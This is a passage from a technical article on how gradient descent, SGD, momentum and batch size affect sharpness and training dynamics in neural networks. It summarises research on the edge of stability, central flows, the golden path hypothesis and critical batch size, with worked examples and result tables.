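2. **Blow-up.** With z above zero, each step flips the sign of x and makes it slightly larger. After about 160 steps, x² reaches 2 and the sharpness is about 103.
3. **Self-stabilisation.** Once x² exceeds 2, z starts to fall. The bounces keep growing until the sharpness is back at 100, by which time they reach about 5 on either side.
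4. **Return to stability.** Below 100, the bounces shrink. The sharpness drops to about 97 before they become small enough for it to rise again.

The same thing happens on a general loss because of the third-order term in its Taylor expansion. Let S be the sharpness and x the displacement along the sharpest direction. At the displaced point the gradient contains an extra ½x²∇S, so a step against the gradient also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so successive bounces add to it instead of cancelling. With y for the excess of the sharpness over 2/η, the updates become

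x → −(1 + ηy)x and y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which moving downhill raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the bounces reduce it. Both are 1 in the example. The two effects balance when x² = 2α/β.

In the two-weight valley, this balance also stops progress, because the only way downhill is towards higher sharpness, but a network has many other directions in which to descend. Damian and colleagues prove that GD then stays near the path of a constrained method, which takes gradient steps but always returns to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable and that sharpening continues along the constrained path. In one of their runs, a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02 reached the edge after about 2,200 steps, and its sharpness then hovered around 2/η = 100.

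### The path that the bounces average out to

In real networks several directions often become unstable together, and their bounces interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid tracking them by averaging over time. The bounces cancel on average, but their squares do not, so the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½⟨x²⟩∇S],

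where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared bounce. Only one value of ⟨x²⟩ keeps the sharpness at 2/η, and it is again 2α/β. Putting it into the equation removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness any further. The result is the central flow. It coincides with gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then slides along the boundary of the stable region.

A larger learning rate η moves the weights along this path faster but confines them to a smaller, flatter region.

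Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally and tested it on real networks, including a Vision Transformer trained with full batches and squared error on part of CIFAR-10, with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and the curvature in a second direction reached it at about step 3,600. Once sharpness reached the limit, GD moved steadily further from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The central flow also predicted the average size of the bounces in each unstable direction, even when three directions were unstable together. The squared-gradient penalty from the modified loss improved little on gradient flow while sharpness was below the limit, and failed once sharpness reached it.

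The central flow becomes less accurate at very high learning rates and when the loss has large spikes, and errors are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since given the central flow a firmer basis by deriving it as the formal limit of GD in a specific regime. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative that, unlike the central flow, reproduces the way sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, although both flows match GD's overall path on a convolutional network. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes another alternative, which tracks GD more closely than the central flow does on a two-weight test loss.

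All of this happens without sampling. GD with large steps already avoids sharp regions, and already leaves the path that gradient flow takes.

### Mini-batches have a lower limit

Under SGD the full-batch sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and lower still for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles at 2/η whatever the batch size. They call it batch sharpness:

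batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²].

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a batch B, and E averages over batches. Batch sharpness measures how sharply each batch's loss curves along the step computed from that batch. On quadratic losses, a step increases the loss on its own batch on average exactly when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size.

Take one weight and two training examples with losses 2x² and ½x², whose curvatures are 4 and 1. The full-batch sharpness is their mean, 2.5. The gradients are 4x and x, so with one example per batch the batch sharpness is

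(4 × 16 + 1 × 1)/(16 + 1) ≈ 3.8.

The steeper example also has the larger gradient, so it affects the updates more. The average curvature of this loss is 2.5, so GD is stable for η up to 2/2.5 = 0.8. With one random example per step, SGD multiplies the expected value of x² by 1 − 5η + 8.5η², which is below 1 only if η is below 0.59. At η = 0.7, GD would converge to this minimum, while the expected value of x² would grow under SGD. Both examples have zero gradient at x = 0, so this instability comes from the curvature varying between examples, not from gradient noise at the minimum.

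*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) cites analyses in which, in many dimensions, the stability of GD depends only on the largest curvature, while that of SGD can depend on a combination of all the curvatures, such as their sum.

Andreyev and Beneventano tested whether batch sharpness limits training by changing the learning rate or batch size partway through training small image classifiers with squared error. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled near 2/η again. The full-batch sharpness was below 2/η both before and after the change, so it could not have caused the instability. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch started a new phase of sharpening. Above a certain batch size, SGD behaved much like GD.

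Adding noise to full-batch GD mostly failed to reproduce SGD's effect on sharpness. One experiment compared SGD with batches of 16 against three noisy versions of GD. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes both the gradient and the curvature at every step, lowered the sharpness well below 2/η. Adding either of two kinds of Gaussian noise to the gradient left the sharpness near 2/η.

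### A formula for the gap

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, nevertheless derive the gap from gradient noise alone. They add gradient noise, with variance σ² along the sharpest direction, to the self-stabilisation equations. The update for x gains a random term of variance η²σ², and the average update for y stays the same.

For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² must still be 2α/β, exactly as without noise. For x² to hold steady as well, its average must satisfy

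E[x²] = (1 + ηy)² E[x²] + η²σ².

Dropping the small term in y² gives 2ηy · E[x²] = −η²σ². Substituting 2α/β for E[x²] then gives y = −ηβσ²/(4α), so the sharpness settles below 2/η by

ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α).

In mini-batch training, noise causes part of the bouncing that keeps the sharpness low. The sharpness therefore has to stay low enough for each step to damp the bounces, or they would become too large.

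With η = 0.02 the limit is 100. If βσ²/α = 4,000, the formula gives a gap of 20, so the sharpness settles at 80. Halving the batch size doubles σ², which raises the predicted gap to 40. Both gaps are too large for the approximation to be accurate. Keeping the y² term increases the first gap from 20 to about 28. In the second case there is no steady state, because the noise from a single step already exceeds the amount of bouncing that balances the sharpening. In general, the equations have a steady state only if the formula gives a gap of at most a quarter of 2/η. The theorem assumes weak noise, which excludes cases without a steady state.

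Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. These are the levels at which the full-batch sharpness settled:

| Network | Full-batch GD | SGD, batches of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh units | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 | 71 |

With batches of 1,000, the fully connected network settled at 207.4, almost the same as under GD. The network's gap scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, compared with −1 in the formula, and the measured noise variance scaled as the batch size to the power −1.21.

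The formula's prediction for the size of the gap remains untested, because α is hard to measure. The formula needs α on the smooth constrained path, but α measured at the bouncing weights was often negative. The convolutional network's gap is also more than a third of 2/η, so the formula cannot apply to it literally. At a batch size of 200, the gap was larger at small learning rates, 4.3 at η = 0.005 against 2.3 at η = 0.02, although the formula contains a factor of η. The other quantities in the formula also change with η and could reverse the trend, but the formula doesn't predict that they will.

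The earlier noise experiments also conflict with the idea that gradient noise along the sharpest direction causes the gap. If it did, suitable Gaussian noise should lower the sharpness too, but Andreyev and Beneventano report that it did not. The batch-size measurements cannot separate the effect of gradient noise from that of variation in curvature, because shrinking the batch increases both by the same factor. Both may contribute, and telling them apart would take runs that change only one. The two-example model suggests that variation in curvature alone can lower the limit.

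### Momentum lowers one limit and raises the other

Momentum makes the effect of sampling much larger. Let μ be its coefficient, written β in earlier sections. In full-batch GD, momentum raises the stability limit from 2/η to 2(1 + μ)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that with small batches momentum lowers the limit, and batch sharpness settles at about 2(1 − μ)/η. With η = 0.004 and μ = 0.9, the limit is 950 for large batches and about 50 for small ones, compared with 500 without momentum. In the experiments on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, small batches had at most 16 examples. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes between the two regimes.

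For a single direction, they work out the largest stable step size exactly:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + μ)) + s²/(2a(1 − μ)),

where a is the mean curvature and s² is its variance across batches. In the two-example model, a = 2.5 and s² = 2.25. Without momentum this gives 0.59, as before. Setting μ = 0.9 raises GD's limit from 0.8 to 1.52 but lowers SGD's from 0.59 to 0.19. Momentum carries the bounces of full-batch GD into one another so that they partly cancel, but it accumulates the random variation between batches.

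The results of the interventions were consistent with this. With batches of 16, raising the momentum μ from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through training caused a loss spike, after which the sharpness settled at a lower level. With batches of 4, SGD with momentum 0.9 at η = 0.001 and plain SGD at η = 0.01 reached about the same full-batch sharpness, as the small-batch limit implies, but their weights followed different paths. Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that batch sharpness governs training with momentum outside the small-batch regime, and they tested only small image models.

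### What is left for sampling to explain

Without momentum, the step size accounts for most of the flatness in the fully connected network. Sharpness followed 2/η under both GD and SGD across the five learning rates that Liao and colleagues tried, so doubling η would roughly halve it. Reducing the batch from the whole training set to 50 images lowered the sharpness by only 8%. In the convolutional network the reduction was 35%, so sampling matters much more there. With high momentum and very small batches, sampling can matter more than any reasonable change in the learning rate.

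Sampling acts largely by lowering the limit that a finite step size places on sharpness. If η is so small that the sharpness never approaches this limit, neither large-step instability nor batch-to-batch variation in curvature keeps training out of sharp regions. Only slower effects remain, such as drift along a valley floor. Comparing SGD at a high learning rate with GD at a low one therefore overstates the effect of noise, because GD would also have found flatter regions at the higher rate.

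But matching SGD's sharpness does not guarantee reaching the same solution. Geiping and colleagues gained nothing from doubling their full-batch learning rate until they added the gradient penalty. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites theory showing that, in diagonal linear networks, large steps can help SGD recover sparse solutions but make GD worse at it. SGD also does not always reach flatter solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) found that all four of its models ended at sharper solutions as the noise in the labels became more uneven.

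Nearly all the evidence for the edge of stability under SGD also comes from squared error. When Liao and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with cross-entropy, the sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105, far below the limit of 200, and then fell to between 14 and 18. Full-batch GD and SGD with every batch size ended in that range, so on that task neither the step-size limit nor the stochastic gap could explain any difference in their accuracy on new data.

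## Does the effect of noise survive when each example is seen once?

Most of the experiments described so far are offline, meaning they train a network on the same images many times. Online training uses each example only once. In offline training, many settings of the weights fit the training sample, and noise can affect which of them training reaches. Online training has no fixed sample to overfit, so noise could help only by leading training to weights with a lower loss on the whole population of possible examples.

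The distinction matters most for language models. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern language-model training, unlike typical image training, does not make many passes over its data. This training also usually stops far before convergence, because training a larger model on less text makes better use of the same computation.

The variance penalty that Smith and colleagues derived arises because shuffled training uses each batch only once per epoch. With fresh data, successive batches are independent, so the average SGD run matches GD on the population loss to second order in η, and the penalty disappears. Weaker effects of higher order in η, such as drift along a valley floor, can remain.

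### Small and large batches, step by step

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained three networks both ways, with several batch sizes each:

| Network | Online data | Offline data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet, ten passes with randomly altered images | 128,000 ImageNet images |
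| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a large collection of web text | about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) |

They compared runs after equal numbers of gradient steps, which ignores the extra computation that a large batch needs. With repeated data, the large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but levelled off sooner, and the small batches ended with a lower loss. With fresh data, the large batches had a lower test loss at every step. The repeated-data curves followed the fresh-data curves for most of training, then levelled off.

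Vyas and colleagues describe the offline large-batch runs as stuck at worse local minima. But the curves show performance on new data, so worse results could come from either a bad minimum or overfitting. At a given step, a run with batches 16 times as large has also used each example 16 times as often.

The ImageNet runs only approximate online training because they used each image ten times, so the other two experiments are cleaner tests. The lack of benefit from mini-batch noise does not follow automatically from using fresh data. A small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even online, so favoring some solutions over others can still help when no example repeats. Mini-batch noise did not create a useful preference of this kind.

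### Changing the batch size partway

Large batches could do better online either because they find a better region that noisy runs never reach, or because noisy runs follow the same route less efficiently. To tell these apart, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, some number of steps behind. The noisy phase had slowed progress but had not led the network to a different region. On CIFAR-5m, the curves joined with no lag. When the batch size was reduced partway through, the loss jumped up and then followed the curve of the noisier run.

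Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the team also compared the learned functions. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For example, the distance between predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2. After the switch, the distance between the formerly noisy model and a low-noise model at the same loss was almost the same as the distance between two low-noise models from different random starts. Without the switch, the noisy model's distance was larger. The result also held for CIFAR-5m when all runs started from the same weights.

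This rules out a systematic difference much larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but not a smaller one. The low-noise runs still used mini-batches of 512, so any conclusion about noiseless training is an extrapolation.

### The golden path hypothesis

Vyas and colleagues propose that, in natural online settings, SGD takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow, which they call the golden path. Once the noise falls, both the loss and the learned function should soon match those of a run that had low noise from the start.

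They prove a version for quadratic losses with Gaussian noise of constant strength. Along a direction with curvature λ, one step gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − ηξₜ.

The noise averages to zero, so the average of wₜ over many runs is (1 − ηλ)ᵗw₀, the same as GD's position. The expected loss is GD's loss plus a term proportional to the noise variance, so more noise never lowers it. The same equation explains the rapid recovery after a switch. Each step multiplies the variance left over from earlier noise by (1 − ηλ)². With η = 0.1 and λ = 1 this factor is 0.81, so less than 1% of that variance remains after 22 steps.

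A quadratic bowl has only one minimum, however, so the proof doesn't show whether noise would affect which of two basins training reaches. In the tilted valley described earlier, noise can carry the weights into the deeper minimum whether or not the data are fresh. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a toy example in which noise helps training escape sharp minima. They also say that the hypothesis fails offline, and that a naive version fails for the weights because, for example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its function. The hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim about the problems people train on in practice.

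Corlouer and colleagues found that their deep linear networks learned the same features in the same order with and without noise, and they call for work on when the hypothesis holds.

### Tests at larger scale

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, repeated the switching experiment with language models of up to 1.1 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens. After a switch from small to large batches, the loss quickly matched that of a run that had used large batches throughout. They found this "fast catch-up" across architectures and model sizes. Switching late worked better than switching early or keeping one batch size.

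Their theory covers linear regression with fresh data, where the expected loss above the minimum is roughly

t^(−s) + ησ² ∫ K(t − τ)/b(τ) dτ, with K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)).

Here t is the number of steps times η, b(τ) is the batch size at time τ, and σ² is the variance of the errors in the targets. The exponent s is smaller for harder tasks, and β measures how quickly the curvatures fall off from one direction to the next. The first term is the progress that full-batch descent would make. The second adds up past noise, weighted by K, which shrinks as the noise gets older. K shrinks more slowly than it would for a single direction because some directions have very little curvature. With β = 1.5, about a fifth of the noise from a long small-batch phase remains at t = 100 after the switch, and a tenth at t = 1,000.

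On hard tasks the first term falls slowly, so the best use of a fixed amount of data is to take many small-batch steps and switch to large batches near the end. In this formula, small batches help because they allow more steps, and the noise itself has no benefit.

Production-scale training also shows little sign that noise is needed. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a language model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, using Muon with batches of 25, 50 and 75 million tokens. If noise steered training towards better models, scores on later tests should have declined as the batch grew. Average scores showed no steady decline in coding (62.2, 63.7 and 61.9) or commonsense (82.4, 82.3 and 82.6), though mathematics fell slightly, from 82.5 to 81.5. However, the larger-batch runs began with much smaller batches, so they were not low in noise from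 the start.

### What a smaller batch buys

Vyas and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they plotted their CIFAR-5m results against examples seen instead of steps: larger batches were worse. A simple model shows why both rankings can hold. Suppose the loss has curvature λ in every direction. The expected change in loss from one step is

−η‖∇L‖² + ½λη²(‖∇L‖² + tr Σ/b).

Let B = tr Σ/‖∇L‖², the ratio that appeared in the analysis of Adam. Choosing the best η for each batch size makes the loss fall by (‖∇L‖²/2λ) · b/(b + B). The number of steps needed is then proportional to 1 + B/b, and the number of examples to b + B. If B stays at 1,000 and noiseless training would take 1,000 steps, the costs are:

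| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101,000 | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

The total compute depends on the number of examples processed, while the training time depends on the number of steps, provided there are enough machines to process a whole batch at once. Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the time by a factor of 5.5 and increases compute by 80%. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the time by only 45% and multiplies compute by 5.5.

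The critical batch size is the size up to which a larger batch, with a suitably adjusted learning rate, leaves the loss after a given number of tokens almost unchanged. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *Seesaw*, put it at about 256,000 tokens for a language model with 150 million weights. These are their validation losses after about 3 billion tokens of C4, with 1,024 tokens per sequence:

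| Sequences per batch | Steps, from these figures | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22,900 | 3.028 |
| 256 | 11,400 | 3.035 |
| 512 | 5,700 | 3.070 |
| 1,024 | 2,900 | 3.121 |

All four runs used the same amount of computation. Halving the steps from 22,900 to 11,400 raised the loss by 0.007, and halving them from 5,700 to 2,900 raised it by 0.052.

The ratio B is a popular estimate of the critical size, but it assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly for two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They continued training from saved checkpoints for 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes and recorded the size at which the loss began to get worse. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.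 The estimate from B was too low by several orders of magnitude.

They then trained the smaller model on 658 billion tokens in three ways. Batches of 1,024 documents took about 157,000 steps and reached a loss of 2.549. Batches of 4,096 took a quarter as many steps and reached 2.551. Batches that started at 1,024 and doubled two times as the critical batch size grew took about 89,000 steps and reached 2.543. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) attributes the benefit of schedules like the third to gradient noise that grows as the weights move away from their starting point.

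Lowering the learning rate late in training reduces noise, as enlarging the batch does, so Meterez and colleagues use larger batches in place of some of the decay. They prove that, for SGD on linear regression with noisy targets, doubling the batch is as good as halving the learning rate, up to a constant factor. For Adam, they double the batch and divide the learning rate by √2. This method matched cosine decay in their language models with about 36% fewer steps, but it failed when the batch was well above the critical size. Noise is small at those sizes, but steps whose length does not shrink with the gradient can still bounce around a minimum. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that, at such batch sizes, a constant learning rate with weight averaging generally beat cosine decay in longer runs, perhaps because averaging cancels the bouncing.

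### Why SGD needs small batches and Adam does not

The critical batch size depends on the optimiser. Srećković and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, clipping the gradients and tuning the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. They measured perplexity, where a value of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens:

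| Sequences per batch | Steps, from these figures | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39,700 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 28.2 | 33.1 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.4 | 65.9 |

With even smaller batches and long runs, SGD overtook Adam, including on a model with a billion weights. Without clipping, SGD diverged at large batch sizes, but clipping made no difference at small ones. Marek and colleagues reduced the batch to a single sequence and found that SGD without momentum matched a standard Adam recipe on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They tried four learning rates for SGD and used published settings for Adam. When they tuned both on a smaller model, SGD did slightly worse than Adam.

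The gap between Adam and SGD on language is narrowest with small batches, where gradient noise is strongest. This counts against an older explanation that Adam does better because it copes better with extreme noise. Srećković and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a gap in full-batch training. The narrow gap at small batch sizes does not mean that noise helps SGD, because small batches also give many more steps for the same amount of text, and SGD improved greatly at large batch sizes when it trained for longer.

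Their explanation compares SGD with SignSGD, a simple stand-in for Adam. Early in training, SGD's average progress per step does not depend on the batch size, so most of a large batch is wasted. If a weight has gradient g and its noise has standard deviation σ per example, the average sign of the batch gradient is

erf(√(b/2) · g/σ),

where erf is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. With g/σ = 0.1, the average is 0.08 for a batch of 1, 0.16 for 4, 0.68 for 100 and almost 1 for 1,000. Larger batches therefore make each step of SignSGD more effective until the value approaches 1. Optimisers that use more information about curvature can benefit from still larger batches. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), Muon gained almost nothing beyond 40 million tokens per batch. A method that uses much fuller curvature information, with 240 million tokens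 per batch, reached the same loss in 54 steps, a sixteenth as many.

### An optimiser whose path depends on the noise

The erf formula also shows a weakness in the golden path argument. The proof for quadratics relies on noise averaging out of an SGD update, which does not happen when the update takes signs. The average noisy path can therefore differ from the noiseless one even with fresh data.

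Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, work this out for Muon, which keeps the directions of each layer's gradient matrix but gives them all equal strength. In a two-layer linear network, let θ be the learned strength of a mode and λ its target strength. Up to the units of time, the full-batch and noisy versions follow

dθ/dt = √θ · sign(λ − θ) and dθ/dt = √θ · (λ − θ).

Under Muon without noise, modes with targets of 1.0 and 0.4 grow at the same speed until the weaker one is fully learned. With strong noise, the stronger mode grows 2.5 times as fast at the start, so the network comes closer to learning the modes one after another, as it does under gradient descent. Simulations with small batches showed this ordering, while full-batch Muon learned the modes in parallel.

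The evidence from language models is much weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens and measured its total effective rank, roughly the number of significant directions in its weight matrices. Quadrupling the batch size raised this rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate rose in proportion. Every run used the same amount of text, so the larger batches also took a quarter as many steps, which could explain such a small difference.
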